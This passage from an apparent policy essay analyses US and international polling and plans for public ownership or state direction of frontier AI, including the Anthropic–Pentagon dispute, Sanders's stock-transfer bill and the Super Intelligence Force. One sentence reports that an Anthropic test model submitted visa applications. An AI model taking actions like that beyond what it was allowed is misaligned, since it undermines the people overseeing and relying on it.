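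| Change Research, March | The company decides, the military may use the technology regardless, or the two compromise | 42% | 17% | Not given | Not given |
| Change Research, March | Anthropic or Hegseth | 47% | 31% | 78% | 14% |

More respondents sided with the company than with the Pentagon in every poll, including the one for *The Economist*, which had no obvious stake in the answer. But the company had a majority only in ITIF's poll, where the question named the two uses that people find most alarming. The wording of YouGov's question may also have favored the company, because "any way it wants" makes the military sound unreasonable. Hegseth was asking for any *lawful* use, and none of these polls seems to have asked people to choose between that and the company's restrictions.

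### Agreement on the limits, disagreement on who sets them

The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' support for the company's side was 15 points in ITIF's poll, 40 in YouGov's and 64 in Change Research's, which asked about Anthropic and named Hegseth. ITIF's poll came before Trump and Hegseth publicly denounced Anthropic. It's impossible to say how much of the growth comes from the wording and how much from the events, but both probably led people to answer based on their view of the administration rather than of AI. In Change Research's poll, Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%, while independents sided with Anthropic by 60% to 17%.

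Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on the disputed uses of AI. In ITIF's poll, 79% of respondents, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans, wanted a person to make the final decision whenever the military uses lethal force. Three-quarters thought AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Republicans were more divided on AI-powered mass surveillance, but even among them, more called it too dangerous (45%) than necessary for safety (40%).

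Many Republicans therefore wanted a limit that Anthropic was defending but still sided with Hegseth. They may have trusted the military to respect the limit without a contract, or disliked having a company enforce it. If so, a federal law setting the limit might satisfy many people on both sides. Change Research reports that people who gave some other answer to its first question often called for congressional oversight.

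Compulsion had much less support when a poll offered a compromise. In ITIF's poll, 35% supported using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, and 45% opposed it. Republicans supported it by 54% to 29%, and Democrats opposed it by 57% to 28%. In Change Research's poll, which included a negotiated compromise as an option, 17% wanted the military to use the technology whether or not the company agreed.

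In its poll, ARI asked what the government should do if a company refused to allow its technology to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Negotiating "limits or safeguards" was the most popular answer, at 41%. Another 12% would require the company to allow those uses, 16% would ban it from doing business in the United States, and 31% were not sure. The poll did not offer the most ordinary response, buying from another company, so some people who chose negotiation may have wanted the government to leave the company alone.

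People also trusted the military less on AI than its general standing would suggest. When ITIF's pollsters asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics review board, 14% chose the military, 14% chose AI companies, and 25% were not sure. The military did much better in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, in which people rated each institution separately. People seem to prefer outsiders with no weapons or products of their own when they can pick only one institution.

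ARI's poll found a similar lack of trust on surveillance. About a quarter of respondents trusted the federal government a great deal or a fair amount to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them, and about 60% had little or no trust. Two-thirds wanted the military to adopt safeguards against both uses that Anthropic prohibited.

In these polls, a plurality liked having someone outside the chain of command who could refuse. The polls were about a private supplier, so they don't show how people would react to a government that built its own models. A military-led project would have no such supplier, so its planners would need a substitute. An independent review board would be more popular than the military's own assurances.

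### Autonomous weapons and rivalry

More Americans oppose developing autonomous weapons than support it, but the balance reverses if other countries develop them first. Gallup, in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, surveyed 3,128 adults online between April 25 and May 5, 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Strong support roughly doubled, from 12% to 25%.

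A government could easily use this finding to justify a weapons program. Officials can nearly always say that a rival is ahead or about to be, and the evidence is usually classified. In 1942 the builders of the atomic bomb believed that Germany might get one first, and they were wrong. If the public cannot check what China has built, people who would support autonomous weapons only in response to China's have not consented to them.

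"Developing" such weapons can also mean research alone or research followed by deployment. ITIF's poll separated the two and found that 49% wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, while only 21% supported both and 13% opposed even research. The 39% in Gallup's survey, and also the 53%, may therefore include many people who want the country to research these weapons but not use them.

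Some respondents were probably confused. In ARI's poll, 29% agreed that AI weapons should in some cases be allowed to decide on their own to take a human life, but only 13% opposed a rule that a human operator must approve lethal force. Anyone who would let a weapon decide alone should also oppose that rule. The first question began "Do you believe" but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which probably added to the confusion.

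The public is less opposed to military AI that does not choose targets. In Gallup's survey, more people thought AI would improve threat detection and intelligence analysis than thought it would harm them. However, in each of the five areas the survey covered, 20% to 32% of people had no view.

Opinion on military AI in general also shifts easily. In the Reagan Institute's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025), 27% of respondents at first called more military AI a good idea, and nearly half were undecided. Support rose to 38% or 39% when respondents were told either that AI could give the United States a strategic advantage over China or that military policy often requires safeguards, such as human oversight of AI systems in lethal situations. Most of the increase came from people who had been undecided.

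A promise of human oversight persuaded about as many people as an appeal to rivalry, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build support for a cautious project. But people responded to the promise before anyone had kept it, and the word "often" allowed exceptions. The dispute with Anthropic began three months later, over whether to put such a safeguard into a contract.

Support was also low to begin with, at 27%, though it had risen seven points from 2023. Seck reports that general confidence in the military has since dropped, but it isn't clear whether support for military AI has dropped too.

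### Project Maven and the right to refuse

Employees of AI companies can also withhold consent by refusing to do the work. Google's staff did so in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun in 2017 that used machine learning to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. Analysts had been spending thousands of hours on this task. Google supplied some of the software, but most of its employees learned of this only when the press reported it in March 2018.

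About 4,000 Google employees eventually signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". Around a dozen resigned. Google replied that its software was for non-offensive purposes and only flagged images for people to review. The protesters thought that identifying targets more accurately would improve targeting, however the contract described the work. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

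Only about one in twenty employees of Google's parent company signed, but Google was competing for a small number of AI researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. The protest did not stop Project Maven. Other contractors, notably Palantir, took over the work, and the program grew. Google later became less patient with protesters, dismissing about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. It dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

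During the dispute, employees of other AI companies tried to stop their employers from replacing Anthropic. In late February 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic. In March, more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She thought surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons acting without human authorization had needed more deliberation than they got.

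OpenAI said that its agreement contained the same two limits as Anthropic's, and it tightened the language on surveillance a few days after signing. The change followed criticism from staff, customers and the public, so it's hard to say how much the staff achieved. They did not stop the agreement. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, but within days Google reportedly agreed to do it.

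AI researchers are a small group with unusual views and salaries, so their refusal to help does not show that the public objects. A supporter of the Pentagon could fairly argue that engineers have no more right than Amodei to overrule an elected government, but an engineer who resigns is only declining to help. Her reasons may also tell voters something about a program that they would not otherwise hear, because staff usually know what a model can do, and how often it fails, well before the public does.

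That source of information would largely disappear in a classified project. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. He was one of very few scientists to leave for reasons of conscience, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why. Civilian researchers in a secret AI project could also resign, but under their security clearances they could not disclose what had worried them, and uniformed staff could not leave at will.

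## Public ownership and federal direction of AI: American plans of 2025 and 2026

The main federal plans of 2025 and 2026 range from scientific computing at the national laboratories to a bill that would move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. Nearly all of them leave private companies building the most capable models, and none comes close to a secret project staffed by military personnel.

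| Plan | Who would own the models | Who would direct the work | Who would oversee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | The government or its partners, depending on the agreement | The Department of Energy | The White House |
| Executive order on early access, June 2026 | The companies | The companies | Federal reviewers, if a company agrees |
| Trump administration's public stake, under discussion in June 2026 | The companies, with the government as part owner | The companies, unless the shares carry control | Undecided |
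| Sanders bill, June 2026 | The companies, with a public fund holding half the stock | Company boards that include public representatives | The shareholders, including the public |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | The companies | The companies, under voluntary commitments | Outside auditors and officials who answer to the president |

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models on the data, and use those models to plan and run experiments in fields such as fusion and biotechnology.

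This project is state-run, but it is not yet a frontier AI project. The order calls for models specialized in particular sciences. The department depends on companies for general-purpose models, and in December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its computers are also much smaller than the companies' largest data centers.

Genesis would still be the easiest of these plans to turn into a frontier project. The department already has secure sites and cleared staff, and it has long hired contractors to run its laboratories. Congress would have some say over the change, because work under the order depends on money that Congress provides. But the order's yearly progress report goes to the president, and legislators might see the change only as a larger computing budget.

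### Asking for early access

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking AI companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before releasing them. Compliance is voluntary (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A few weeks earlier, Trump had backed out of signing another, reportedly stronger order.

A president can request a review without a new law, but a company can refuse, or release a model that worried the reviewers, without breaking the order. Officials gain an early look at what the models can do. Unless the findings are published, the public learns nothing from the review and has to trust that the reviewers were competent.

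### A public stake, by deal or by law

Three days later, Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said of the American public. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake to administration officials, and that in April he had proposed a public wealth fund to give citizens a share of AI's gains.

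The administration had already made 30 investment deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, in industries such as semiconductors and minerals, according to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. Patrick Schena, who studies government investment funds at Tufts University, adds that different agencies made these deals independently and that the income goes to the government without a designated use. Vice President JD Vance indicated in June that the White House would support similar deals with AI companies.

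Two of the earlier deals gave the government very different rights. It acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 but took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In U.S. Steel it holds a single "golden share", which pays no dividends but lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters. A stake like the one in Intel would give taxpayers part of an AI company's profits but almost no control over it. A golden share would earn taxpayers nothing but could let the president block the release of an AI model.

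On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The companies would pay the tax in shares, which would go to a public fund. Ordinary Americans would get dividends, voting rights and representation on the companies' boards.

The simplest way for a company to pay would be to issue as many new shares as it already has. If it had 100 shares, it would issue another 100 to the fund, and an investor who had owned 10% would own 5%. But AI companies often sell new shares to raise money. If this one later sold 50 more, the fund would hold 100 out of 250, or 40%. Because the tax applies only once, the fund would have to buy more shares to keep its half. Half the stock may also carry much less than half the votes if the company's founders hold shares with extra voting power.

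### The Super Intelligence Force

The most recent plan is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026. Its name, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, is the most military-sounding of the plans, but the force has very little power of its own. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, as members too.

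The Force's legal basis is thin. Trump announced it in a social media post, and the Associated Press account of the launch mentions no statute or executive order. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), in The News International, noted that he did not say what powers it would have. A president can form a group of his own officials without asking Congress, but the group can't give orders to a company unless one of its members already has that authority.

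Some of them have relevant authority. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it could arguably act against a laboratory that publicly promised a safety audit and never arranged one. The Pentagon can cancel contracts or apply the supply-chain label it used against Anthropic. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, which gives him access to secrets but no regulatory powers.

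The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on October 15. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of the models. They discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system through which laboratories report hacks and other failures. Anthropic would therefore report such incidents to a senior official of the department that blacklisted it.

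That week the leaders had warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

So far, the Force has mostly set deadlines for promises that companies had already made. In late September six companies signed a four-point accord on independent audits and internal controls, which Trump called "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The accord remains nonbinding, but on December 3 the Force and the companies set deadlines for its four main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says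 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with deadlines for control standards and board reviews in January.

Duball's description is hard to reconcile with that of Conner, who saw what was effectively a licensing system. Both could be right if companies volunteer because they expect trouble if they don't. Outsiders can't tell whether that is the case while the framework remains unpublished.

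The Force could still recommend a much larger federal role. Its members disagree about this, since Vance was open to public shareholdings and Sacks has attacked nationalization. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes the Force's task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Trump promised it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, among others. Voters in the November midterms knew the Force existed, but its conclusions were still three months away.

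### What people told Verasight about a stock transfer

Two weeks after Sanders announced his bill, the polling firm Verasight ran a split-sample experiment on it. Its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covered 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19. About half read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public", and the rest read the same question with Sanders's name in it.

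| Answer | "A Senator" | Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Total support was 69% without Sanders's name and 64% with it. The survey's margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample but a little over 5 points for a difference between the two halves, so chance alone could explain the drop. The fall in mild support, from 48% to 40%, is too large for chance to explain. Naming Sanders probably turned some mild supporters into opponents and a few into strong supporters.

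The 69% support must have extended beyond Democrats, because Verasight weighted the sample to match the 2024 presidential vote.

The result looks less solid because the question offered no "don't know" option. Respondents had to support or oppose a proposal that many of them were probably reading about for the first time. When the same survey asked whether the government or the companies should have the final say in safety disputes, and did offer a "not sure" option, 35% chose it. If a third of respondents had no real view of the stock transfer either, and their answers split like everyone else's, informed support would be about 46% and opposition about 21%, which is still a healthy lead but not a majority.

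The wording helped too. "A fund owned by the American public" sounds better than "the federal government", and the question did not mention what the transfer would cost existing shareholders, including people with retirement savings.

### The government's final say

Verasight found that 49% wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes, even if AI companies disagreed, and only 15% preferred the companies. Support was broader for giving the federal government authority to block an AI system "found to pose a risk", with 81% in favor and 19% against, again with no "don't know". That wording assumes someone has already made the difficult judgment that the system poses a risk.

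Two milder measures, publishing safety test results and having independent evaluators review the most powerful systems before deployment, had even more support, at 89% each. The outside audits that the companies have promised are fairly close to such a review, except that the companies will hire the auditors and can break the promise.

Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation. Verasight's published report does not identify the disagreement behind this question. It was probably not the Pentagon contract dispute, which was about how the military could use Claude, not whether Claude was safe. The 56% is still useful because it shows how many people decline to choose when a poll gives them that option.

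In March, more Americans sided with AI companies than with the Pentagon, but in June more sided with the government. The most likely explanation is that people support whichever side wants limits on AI. In March a company wanted to forbid certain uses, and in June the question was whether someone could stop an unsafe release. People seem to distrust the companies' motives. When asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed, 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies and 9% to protect the public.

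The survey also suggests that a race with China would be a weak public argument for a national project. A quarter of respondents were very concerned about falling behind China, the lowest share for any of six worries, while 46% were very concerned about AI that humans could no longer control or shut down.

### Democratic voters and public operation

In September 2026, one poll asked Democratic voters about "public ownership and operation" of several industries, including AI, rather than ownership alone. Chance Phillips, who argues for nationalization, commissioned the poll from the Center for Strategic Politics, and the results file carries the name of the magazine *Liberal Currents*.

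In *Popularist Public Ownership* (People's Policy Project, 2026), Phillips reports that a supermajority of voters supported public ownership and operation of health care and the electrical grid, and a slight majority supported it for railroads. For AI, he writes only that far more voters were in favor than opposed. This wording suggests that public ownership of AI fell short of majority support and that many voters were undecided.

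The finding is also limited to one party, and the poll was about the 2028 presidential primary, so respondents may have been imagining a Democratic president in charge. Many would presumably answer differently about a laboratory run by Trump's appointees. Respondents could also have taken "artificial intelligence" to mean anything from a chatbot for government forms to the whole of OpenAI.

Phillips concludes that Democratic candidates should call for nationalizing popular targets. Cygnal, a polling firm that works for Republicans, reached nearly the opposite conclusion the same month. In *How Socialism & Negative Emotions Are Driving the Election and Trump Defection*, Cygnal says that voters who warm to socialism are thinking of health care, housing and corporate power, and "are not asking for government ownership of the economy". Both Phillips and Cygnal have a political interest in their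 conclusions, but the two findings are compatible if people want public ownership of particular services but not of everything.

### Why shares and vetoes are not a laboratory

A person can want a dividend from a business without wanting the government to manage it. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which has saved the state's oil revenue since 1976, holds about $91 billion and will pay each eligible resident $1,200 in 2026. The fund owns shares in companies around the world, and Alaskans don't expect their state government to run those companies.

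Sanders's bill goes further, because its shares come with votes and board seats. Verasight's respondents, who did not read about either, approved only of moving stock into a fund. Their answers do not show how they think the fund should use its votes, let alone whether they think federal employees should train the models.

A veto is even further from a state laboratory, because it assumes that someone other than the government is building the model. Neither question mentioned secrecy, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. When RAND asked directly who should manage and operate the most capable systems, fewer than a quarter of respondents chose the US government.

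The 69% and the 81% therefore suggest that the public would accept a stronger regulator and a share of the profits, but even together they are not evidence of a mandate for a national project.

### Objections to public stakes

The first complaint is that taxpayers would be rescuing companies that lose money. OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, and xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Lichtenberg calls a stake in such companies "a bailout in a blazer". The complaint is a good argument against buying newly issued shares at a high price, but a weaker one against Sanders's tax. The government would pay nothing under the tax, so the worst direct outcome would be a fund of worthless stock. But a government that owned half of a failing laboratory might still feel obliged to save it.

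David Sacks wrote in June that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way and could leave Americans with a Chinese-style social credit system. Defenders of public stakes could reply that the fusion is happening anyway, through contracts and private meetings, and that a fund set up by law would at least have published rules. They could also accept a fund that collects dividends but has no voting rights. That would address much of Sacks's worry but remove the public control that Sanders wants.

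A public stake could also weaken the veto that most people support. If a fund owned half of a company worth $1 trillion, and blocking a new model cut the company's value by 10%, the decision would cost the fund $50 billion, and voters would see the loss in their dividends. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety. Supporters can point out that the government already takes a share of company profits through the corporate income tax and still regulates companies. Putting the fund and the safety regulator in separate agencies would help, but it would not stop Congress from pressuring the regulator when dividends fell.

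Schena's doubts are more practical. Someone would have to decide which companies to include, how the fund would earn income, and what would happen if share prices collapsed. Owning the shares would not by itself help people who lose their jobs to AI, because no current rule directs income from federal stockholdings to them. Alaska's public fund has paid dividends for decades, but its investments are spread widely, while an AI fund would depend on a handful of companies in one risky business. Schena thinks an AI fund could be a start, but he doubts that Washington can supply the consensus, discipline and strong governance it would need.

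Shareholders would also challenge the tax in court. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and they would argue that a 50% tax payable in stock is in effect a taking. Investors might refuse to fund the next laboratory for fear of a second "one-time" tax. Sanders defends the tax on grounds of fairness, writing that the wealth from AI should go toward making everyone's life better. That is a reason to tax the companies heavily, but it does not settle whether they should pay in shares or in money.

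The Sanders bill has an advantage on consent over the administration's approach because it can't take effect without a recorded vote in both houses, which would let voters know which members to hold responsible. A stake negotiated between the White House and a company might need no new vote. The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would limit the use of that act to buy shares in companies, but agencies have made their recent deals under various other powers.

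## Publics outside the United States, and a project shared by allies

A vote in Congress could let Americans accept or refuse a state-run AI project, but it would not settle whether anyone else accepts it. About 4.2% of the world's people live in the United States. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) points out that nationalizing American AI would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence.

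### Whose consent counts

The argument for giving people outside the United States a say rests on what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone whose life a decision seriously affects should have some part in making it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence could start a war or end with people losing control of AI altogether. Either disaster would also affect people outside those two countries. Fallout from an American bomb test similarly reached Japanese fishermen in 1954, and they had no vote in American elections.

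The usual reply is that governments answer first to their own citizens. American voters can remove a president who handles AI badly, but they would lose some of that control if he had to follow instructions from abroad. Interest rates also affect foreigners, and hardly anyone thinks foreigners should vote on them. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. (China's position isn't obviously more democratic, since its own citizens cannot vote their government out.)

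The reply is convincing about who should manage an American project but weaker about risk, because a government's duty to its own voters does not entitle it to endanger other people. States have sometimes recognized this without giving foreigners a vote. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, they agreed on a treaty that requires countries to notify each other of nuclear accidents whose fallout could cross borders. A treaty on AI could require similar warnings of thefts and accidents.

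### Trust to regulate AI

In a study published in October 2025, Pew Research Center asked 28,333 people in 24 countries outside the United States, as well as Americans, whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The results below, from *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) and *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), are medians across countries, so half the countries scored higher and half lower, regardless of population.

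| Who would regulate AI | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust in people's own countries ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country and 47% did not. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, as did at least half in South Korea, Hungary, Indonesia and South Africa. People in 14 other countries, including most of those in Europe, broadly distrusted it.

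Many respondents were probably judging the United States in general rather than its AI rules. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted it to do so, compared with 15% of those on the left.

If so, trust in American regulation has probably fallen since. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*, surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. They did not ask about AI, but found the United States more popular than China in only six countries. In Canada, favorable views of the United States fell from 57% in 2023 to 33%, while favorable views of China rose from 14% to 44%.

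According to dev.ua, another survey, included in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, found that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI. This was the lowest share of any country surveyed, and the average was 54%. Pew's figure was 44%, which shows how much such results depend on the survey.

### Trust in the models themselves

None of these surveys asked about building AI. The closest measure of trust in builders is a June 2026 poll by the London consultancy Public First, which asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, whose models they trusted. People trusted models from their own country most, The Next Web reports. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives net scores (trust minus distrust) for foreign models of +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China.

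American models therefore did better in this poll than American regulation did in Pew's. The comparison is rough because the two polls covered different countries, but the gap may arise because people see the models as the work of companies rather than the American government. A state-run project would remove that distinction. A German who now uses a company's chatbot would be using the US government's, and her opinion of that government would matter more.

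### China

Chinese people would be among those most affected by an American project, and they are unlikely to trust it. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) reports parallel surveys in China and the United States. In both countries, respondents trusted their own government most on AI governance and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between.

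Chinese people are also much keener on AI than Americans. In an Edelman survey, 54% of Chinese respondents and 17% of Americans embraced greater use of it, according to Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025). Trust in the state seems to carry over to Chinese models. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people who had used both Chinese and foreign AI. The more they trusted Chinese institutions, the more they favored the Chinese model DeepSeek over ChatGPT. The sample was young and included many students, so it is weak evidence about the whole country.

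One practical reason for preferring a domestic model is easier recourse. An office worker in Shanghai told interviewers for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* that she could defend her rights if something went wrong with her data in China, but wouldn't know whom to call if it leaked to the United States.

Direct questions probably overstate support for the Chinese government, because some people fear that the authorities will see their answers. A list experiment makes individual answers harder to identify. Researchers show one random group three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as one supporting China's leader, Xi Jinping. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference of 0.7 implies that 70% agree with the sensitive statement.

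The table compares the two methods, using *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick) and *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2023).

| Statement | Study and survey date | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi's leadership | Carter and colleagues, June 2020 | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | Carter and colleagues, June 2020 | 91% | About 65% |
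| China's system of government is the best | Carter and colleagues, June 2020 | 86% | Just over 50% |
| Trusts the central government | Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | 90% | 77% |
| Supports removing the president's term limit | Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | 60% | 37% |

(The last row leaves out people who gave a neutral answer when asked directly.)

List experiments are imprecise, and the margin of error around the 77% runs from 56% to 97%. An earlier face-to-face experiment found that direct questions overstated trust by only 4 points, but Carter and colleagues think that experiment's design gave people less anonymity. They treat their own estimates as upper limits because respondents may still have worried about online surveillance.

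None of these experiments asked about AI, so it is unknown how much surveys overstate Chinese support for it. Most of them still find majority support for the government, which is evidence against the idea that the Chinese public secretly rejects it. But even sincere support is not consent if people cannot safely refuse. The result on term limits also suggests that many people who trust the government disagree with particular decisions, which could include a state AI project.

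### CERN as a model

A project shared between countries would give more than one public a formal say. Advocates often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries founded CERN under a treaty that took effect in 1954. The treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so physicists anywhere can check them. Richer members pay more, but each member state has one vote on the governing council, so voters in a small country have a say through the government they elected.

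Particle accelerators resemble frontier AI most in their cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that accelerators outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, and expects the computing clusters for frontier AI to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

A shared AI laboratory could copy CERN's equal votes but not its openness, because it could publish only some of its work, such as research on safety. Frontier models have far more military uses than particle physics does, and publishing a model's weights would give it to everyone. Even if the laboratory kept the weights secret, Bostrom doubts that it could prevent theft with staff from all over the world, some of them perhaps under diplomatic protection. The laboratory would also have to outpace several rivals or persuade governments to stop them, whereas CERN had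 no companies racing to build a larger accelerator.

### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a project like the F-35 fighter program, in which allies helped pay for an American-led project and got access according to their contributions. The United States would build frontier AI with leading companies and allies such as Britain, EU members, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The data centers would be in the United States, and American agencies would guard them.

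Belfield calls a project legitimate if people widely accept it as fair and it spreads its benefits broadly. He adds that AI may bring changes profound enough to require democratic consent. In his own judgment, the partnership ranks above both a national and a private project on legitimacy, because several elected governments would take part. He also ranks it first on safety, but behind a national project on security and last on feasibility.

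The partnership's claim to legitimacy is weaker than its ranking suggests. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, because it would not risk being outvoted. Allies could object or leave, and they have some leverage because no frontier project can do without Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defense.

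Britain's experience with the Manhattan Project is a warning for allies considering a shared project. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but as Belfield notes, the United States denied them the bomb after the war. In a secret 1943 agreement, Roosevelt had promised Churchill that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement when they voted in 1946 to stop sharing atomic information.

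A treaty could protect allies better by giving them more power over time. Bostrom describes how Intelsat, which many countries set up to build a satellite network, gave members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. It also had a second chamber with one vote per country. The United States dominated at first, but its share of power gradually shrank.

The partnership would still be better than a secret national project, because several parliaments would have to debate it before funding it. It might also appeal to Americans, who chose a multinational partnership over their own government in RAND's survey. But the countries on Belfield's list, even with the whole EU included, have only about a seventh of the world's people. The list leaves out India, Nigeria and Kenya, whose publics are among the most willing to trust the United States on AI.

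### Shareholders in many countries

Bostrom would leave AI with private companies and let foreign citizens, pension funds and governments buy shares in them, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Even China could take part. The US government could still block unsafe models, but it would promise not to nationalize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them.

Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a nationalized project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which is slightly more equal.

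That advantage is small, and it depends on treating shares as comparable to votes. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, though he thinks a national project would give them even less and that governments or charities could buy shares for them. A few people could also easily control a widely owned company. His example, which is only an illustration, includes some shares with one vote and others with 1,000. If the founders held 1% of the stock in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

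Buying a share is also consent to an investment, and it does not show that people who could not afford one accept the risks.

One of Bostrom's technical suggestions would give foreigners more power than Belfield's partnership does. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to American data centers, which would run only while enough messages arrived. Shutting them down would take two-thirds of the countries withholding their messages. Bostrom intends this to protect against seizure by the US government, but the government seems unlikely to accept such a switch on a system its armed forces relied on.

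American voters might object to the arrangement. Most of Verasight's respondents supported Sanders's proposed stock transfer, which is close to what Bostrom wants the government to rule out. Foreign shareholders, who would have no vote on the transfer, would bear part of its cost.

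## How public consent would affect oversight and safety practice

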